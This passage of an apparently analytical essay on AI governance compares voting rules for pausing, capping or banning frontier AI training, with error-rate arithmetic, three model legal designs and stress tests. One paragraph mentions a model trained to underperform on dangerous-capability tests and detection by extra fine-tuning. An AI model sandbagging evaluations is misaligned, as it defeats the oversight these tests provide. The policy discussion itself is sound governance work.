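| Any one suffices | 0.008 | 0.657 | ½ (0.8 + 6.57) = 3.7 | ½ (0.08 + 65.7) = 32.9 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.216 | ½ (10.4 + 2.16) = 6.3 | ½ (1.04 + 21.6) = 11.3 |

With these losses, any one body should be able to start a pause, but all three should have to agree to a ban. Requiring all three to agree to a pause makes the expected loss almost seven times as large, and letting any one body impose a ban makes it almost nine times as large.

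The best rule depends on how harmful a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. The two thresholds follow from a general condition that Sah and Stiglitz derive. Moving from "any one" to "two of three" cuts the chance of a false alarm by 0.441 and raises the chance of a missed danger by 0.096. "Any one" is therefore best when a missed danger does more than 0.441/0.096, or 4.6, times as much harm as a false alarm. By the same method, "all three" is best when a false alarm does more than 2.03 times as much harm as a missed danger. Between those thresholds, "two of three" is best.

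Voting serves no purpose when one error is far worse than the other. It is better to pause on every proposal if a missed danger is more than 43 times as bad as a false alarm, and to refuse every proposal if a false alarm is more than 19 times as bad as a missed danger. All these ratios assume that half of proposed pauses are warranted. If only one in five were, the ratio of 4.6 would rise to 18, and two of three would be the best rule for the pause in the table.

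The case for a ban also depends heavily on the three bodies making their mistakes independently. Never banning anything would result in an average loss of 5. Requiring all three bodies to agree would result in a larger one if there is more than a 10% chance that they all repeat one judgement.

### If a false alarm costs more

Some people think an unwarranted pause would be a worse mistake than failing to pause when one is warranted. If we swap the harms assigned to these two mistakes, the last column of the table applies to a pause, and all three bodies should have to agree before one starts.

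We can work out when this is right using Bostrom's figures for remaining life expectancy, which are 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. On these figures, permanently stopping a fatal launch saves 40 years per person, while delaying a safe launch by t years loses 1,360 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) years per person. A one-month delay loses about 2.8 years per person and a one-year delay about 34. Applying these figures to the three-body example gives the following rules.

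| Length of the stop | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Any one suffices |
| 3 months to 2½ years | Two of three |
| 2½ to 33 years | All three must agree |
| Over 33 years, or permanent | Refuse every proposal |

So even someone who accepts these figures should want a short pause to be easy to order. The figures are based on the assumption that a dangerous system, once stopped, never becomes safe. If researchers used the pause to make it safe, one approval would be enough for pauses of up to about eight years. The figures also leave out future generations, and counting them would enormously increase the harm from a missed danger.

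Bostrom lists other ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where there is less oversight. He also points out that old and sick people have the least time to wait.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now and building the government's ability to regulate competently later. In the three-body example, this would improve the bodies' judgement, which helps under every rule. But it gives no protection if the danger comes before the government is ready, so it works better alongside an emergency power than in place of one.

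### Lifting a pause

The vote to lift a pause needs its own rule. Suppose each body approves lifting the pause with probability 0.8 if doing so is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. Suppose also that lifting too early causes a loss of 100, and that six more months of an unnecessary pause cause a loss of 10. The arithmetic is then the same as for the ban. Requiring all three bodies to agree gives an expected loss of 3.8, compared with 32.9 if any one could lift the pause. Any one body should therefore be able to start a pause or prolong it.

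However, a pause may come up for a vote many times. If all three must agree to lift it, an unnecessary pause has a 51% chance of ending at each vote, so it lasts about two votes on average. The chance of lifting a pause that is still needed is only 2.7% at each vote, but it grows to 13% over five votes and 42% over 20, if the mistakes at each vote are independent. Voting every month would therefore be a mistake. Voting every six months means only five votes in two and a half years.

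The voters also need to know whether more waiting would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the danger that a month of pause adds with the danger it removes. Existing models stay in use and could cause a catastrophe during that month, but safety research makes every later model less dangerous. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the research removes more danger than the existing models add. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. A month of safety research at the usual rate then reduces all later danger by about 8%. At the start, this reduction is far larger than the danger added by running the existing models for a month.

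Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan takes the figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start would still lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because developers would resume with more chips and spend less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the chance. That first result contradicts the usual worry about an overhang, but only if faster progress does not make each advance more dangerous. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that safety research is making progress, not just how much time has passed.

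### A pause that one evaluator can start

The first model design is a national law. The numbers in all three designs are starting points for a drafter.

1. Trigger: a model fails a test on a published list, or an evaluator finds evidence of a serious loss of control. Military and other government runs count too.
2. Voters: three evaluators, appointed by different institutions, each with its own staff, budget and tests.
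3. Threshold: any one evaluator can stop training runs of the kind concerned for 60 days. The pause continues if at least one of the other two confirms it using new tests.
4. Default: an unconfirmed stop lapses on day 60, but the clock stops while a developer withholds access that the evaluators need.
5. Review: after confirmation, all three vote every six months and publish their evidence.
6. Exit: lifting the pause takes all three votes during the first two years and two votes after that.

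The trigger resembles one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which the law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. They may resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Requiring confirmation sometimes ends a warranted pause. With confirmation, a danger gets through 4.8% of the time, an unwarranted pause is confirmed 33.5% of the time, and an unwarranted stop lapses after 60 days 32.2% of the time. If these outcomes carry losses of 100, 10 and 1, the expected loss is ½ × (4.8 + 3.35 + 0.32), or 4.2, compared with 3.7 if one evaluator could impose the whole pause alone. Confirmation becomes worthwhile once the loss from an unwarranted pause exceeds about 13, which it easily could if the pause is long. The exit becomes easier after two years for the same reason.

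### A limit that tightens by default

The second design is a treaty between the United States, China and any other countries that join.

1. Trigger: a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies from the day the treaty takes effect.
2. Voters: a technical body, a council consisting of the United States and China, and a conference in which every member has one vote.
3. Threshold: a cut proposed by the technical body takes effect unless both council members object. An increase needs both of them and two thirds of the conference.
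4. Default: if nobody votes, the limit falls every quarter by as much as training methods have improved.
5. Review: the technical body publishes its measurements every quarter, and the conference meets every year.
6. Exit: each increase follows a safety test and at most triples the limit. A member can leave with four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a site that could exceed the limit, and with 12 months' notice otherwise.

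The conference is similar to the one in *Article III* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, too, every party has one vote, and the conference revises the treaty's annexes when an executive council recommends it. In the model design, the conference votes only on increases, so it cannot delay a cut.

A limit could also apply to something other than the size of a training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies spend at least 70% of their computation on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for building more capable models. Another option in the paper is to cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. That cap would still allow a large total risk, about 42% over 18 months if three companies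 were all at the cap.

Fixed shares make the delay predictable but not the risk, and a risk cap does the opposite. In Gan's scenario, the same risk cap causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A country that is only a year ahead could not promise to keep such a cap. A FLOP limit is cruder than either, but inspectors can check it without judging how safe a model is or which work counts as safety research.

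### A permanent ban approved in stages

The third design adds a ban to the treaty that contains the limit.

1. Trigger: members can propose a ban only on systems whose training the limit already stops, and only after a year of research and testing under the limit.
2. Voters: a scientific panel with its own tests, then the conference of members, then national legislatures.
3. Threshold: a majority of the panel, two thirds of the conference, and ratification by states that together hold 80% of the world's AI chips.
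4. Default: the limit stays in force throughout. If any stage rejects the ban, its supporters need new evidence to propose it again.
5. Review: the panel reports every five years. A regulator can tighten the definition of a banned system, but loosening it takes the same approvals as lifting the ban.
6. Exit: lifting the ban takes all three approvals and a licensing system that is ready to take over. No member can exempt itself, and leaving the treaty takes 12 months' notice.

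The bodies vote one after another, so a ban that the panel rejects goes no further. In the three-body example, an unwarranted ban takes 1 + 0.3 + 0.09, or about 1.4, reviews on average instead of three. Sah and Stiglitz note that reviewing in sequence adds delay. That delay could be disastrous for a pause, but it does much less harm for a permanent ban because the limit applies while the bodies decide.

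Governments would probably need some experience working together before the first vote. MIRI describes a path that begins with the United States and China jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then notify each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting binding limits. By the time legislatures voted on a ban, they would have some evidence of whether inspections worked.

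### Four stress tests

The table gives the clause that would probably fail first in each event, followed by a warning sign.

| Event | Pause | Limit | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | Trigger: barely half of all stops win confirmation | Threshold: models at the limit pass every test, but no increase wins approval | Voters: all three bodies rely on the same tests |
| A real danger seen late | Trigger: a little extra training reveals skills that the tests missed | Review: each quarterly cut is larger than the last | Default: copies of a dangerous model turn up elsewhere |
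| A rival outside the agreement catches up | Exit: the rival could draw level before the next review | Exit: the rival's catch-up time falls below the notice period | Threshold: outsiders' share of AI chips grows |
| An interest captures one veto holder | Exit: one evaluator votes the same way whatever the tests show | Threshold: a government blocks increases that its own inspectors support | Threshold: a state demands concessions unrelated to AI |

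#### A false alarm

When no stop is warranted, at least one evaluator will order one 66% of the time. The other two then confirm about half of these orders (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), compared with 96% of warranted ones. If the confirmation rate falls towards half, most of the orders are probably false alarms and the list of triggers is too loose. An unconfirmed stop lasts 60 days. A confirmed one lasts about a year on average, because each six-monthly vote has a 51% chance of ending it.

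A mistaken cut to the limit would probably last longer, since either superpower, or just over a third of the members, could block an increase. Exemptions for individual runs that had passed independent tests would reduce the harm. An unwarranted ban is much more likely to pass if the panel, the conference and the legislatures all make the same mistake. They could easily end up relying on the same few laboratories, so the treaty should pay for separate tests at each stage.

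#### A real danger seen late

A developer may finish training a model before anyone discovers that it is dangerous. The model pause stops the next training run, but people can still use the finished model. Scher and colleagues say that controls would then have to cover the use of models as well as their training, which is more intrusive. A drafter should therefore let the first evaluator's order also suspend the model's use and require the developer to secure its weights.

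Tests may miss the danger because a developer has trained the model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could often detect this by giving the model some extra training on the tested skill and checking whether its score jumps. But good tests take time, and the 60-day default helps a developer if the evaluators are short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal with a similar flaw. The proposal would require the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if the centre missed its deadline. A growing backlog of tests would be a second warning sign for the pause.

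The limit fails if training methods improve too much between reviews. If they reduce the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, the limit loosens by 32% between quarterly cuts. If they reduce it ninefold, the limit loosens by 73%. The faster rate is plausible. The research group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An emergency cut between reviews would help, and under the model treaty it would take both superpowers to stop one.

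The ban would come much too late to stop the model or recover its copies, though it would keep others from building a successor.

#### A rival catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that, in its scenario, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the rival's progress at first comes from what spreads from the leader, and the rival has less left to copy as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

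The model pause would use up this whole year if it lasted as long as an average confirmed false alarm. Its exit clause would fail first, because one evaluator could keep the pause going while the rival caught up. The six-monthly reviews should therefore estimate how long the rival would need to catch up, and the legislature should decide in advance what to do if that time becomes too short.

The margin shrinks the longer a joint limit lasts, because everyone keeps acquiring chips. A rival still six months behind that started racing two years into the agreement would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Gan calculates that a pact between the two countries could hold until month 18.9 in this example. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gained from the pact. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, while doubling it would make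 the pact unworkable from the start.

Longer pauses therefore look difficult. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a five-year joint pause starting in 2035. Gan's figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but they suggest that such a pause would need very cheap monitoring or a limit on the growth of chips.

With a catch-up time of 5.7 months, the limit's short notice period of four months would leave a member less than two months to respond, and the 12-month period would be far too long. *AI breakout time* suggests borrowing from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A treaty could similarly set a minimum catch-up time and tighten its controls on chips whenever the estimate fell below it.

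The ban can take effect while a fifth of the world's AI chips are outside it. Accepting that gap is reasonable because it denies small states a veto, but an outsider could be using those chips to build the banned system. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might then have to choose between living with the risk of a secret project and taking the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

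#### A captured veto holder

Suppose a developer captures one of the three evaluators, which then never orders or confirms a stop. If any one evaluator can impose a pause, the expected loss rises only from 3.7 to about 4.6, because the other two can still act. If all three had to agree, there would never be a pause, and the loss would be 50. For a ban, one body that always refuses raises the loss from 3.8 to 5, since the limit remains as a fallback.

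The pause's exit clause is more vulnerable. A captured evaluator that always votes to lift the pause raises the chance of lifting it when that is dangerous from 2.7% to 9% at each vote. An evaluator that works for a competitor, or is determined to stop AI, could prolong an unnecessary pause until the two-year point. In either case, its votes would no longer follow the test results, so the design requires all three evaluators to publish their evidence.

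A risk cap is also vulnerable to capture. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe, and admits that it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. Its proposal uses a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. With equal weights, if two honest assessors put the monthly risk at 1.4% and a captured one puts it at zero, the average is 0.93%, just under a cap of 1%, while the median is still 1.4%. A government could also use a risk cap to punish a company it disliked, whereas limits on computation apply to every company equally.

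Under the treaty, a government whose companies profit from existing models might block every increase in the limit, because new models would compete with theirs, but it could not block a cut on its own. Any state with more than a fifth of the world's AI chips could refuse to ratify the ban until it got something in return, as some states have done with the nuclear test ban. The limit would stay in force while the other members waited, but waiting would be safe only if they could keep the limit low enough.
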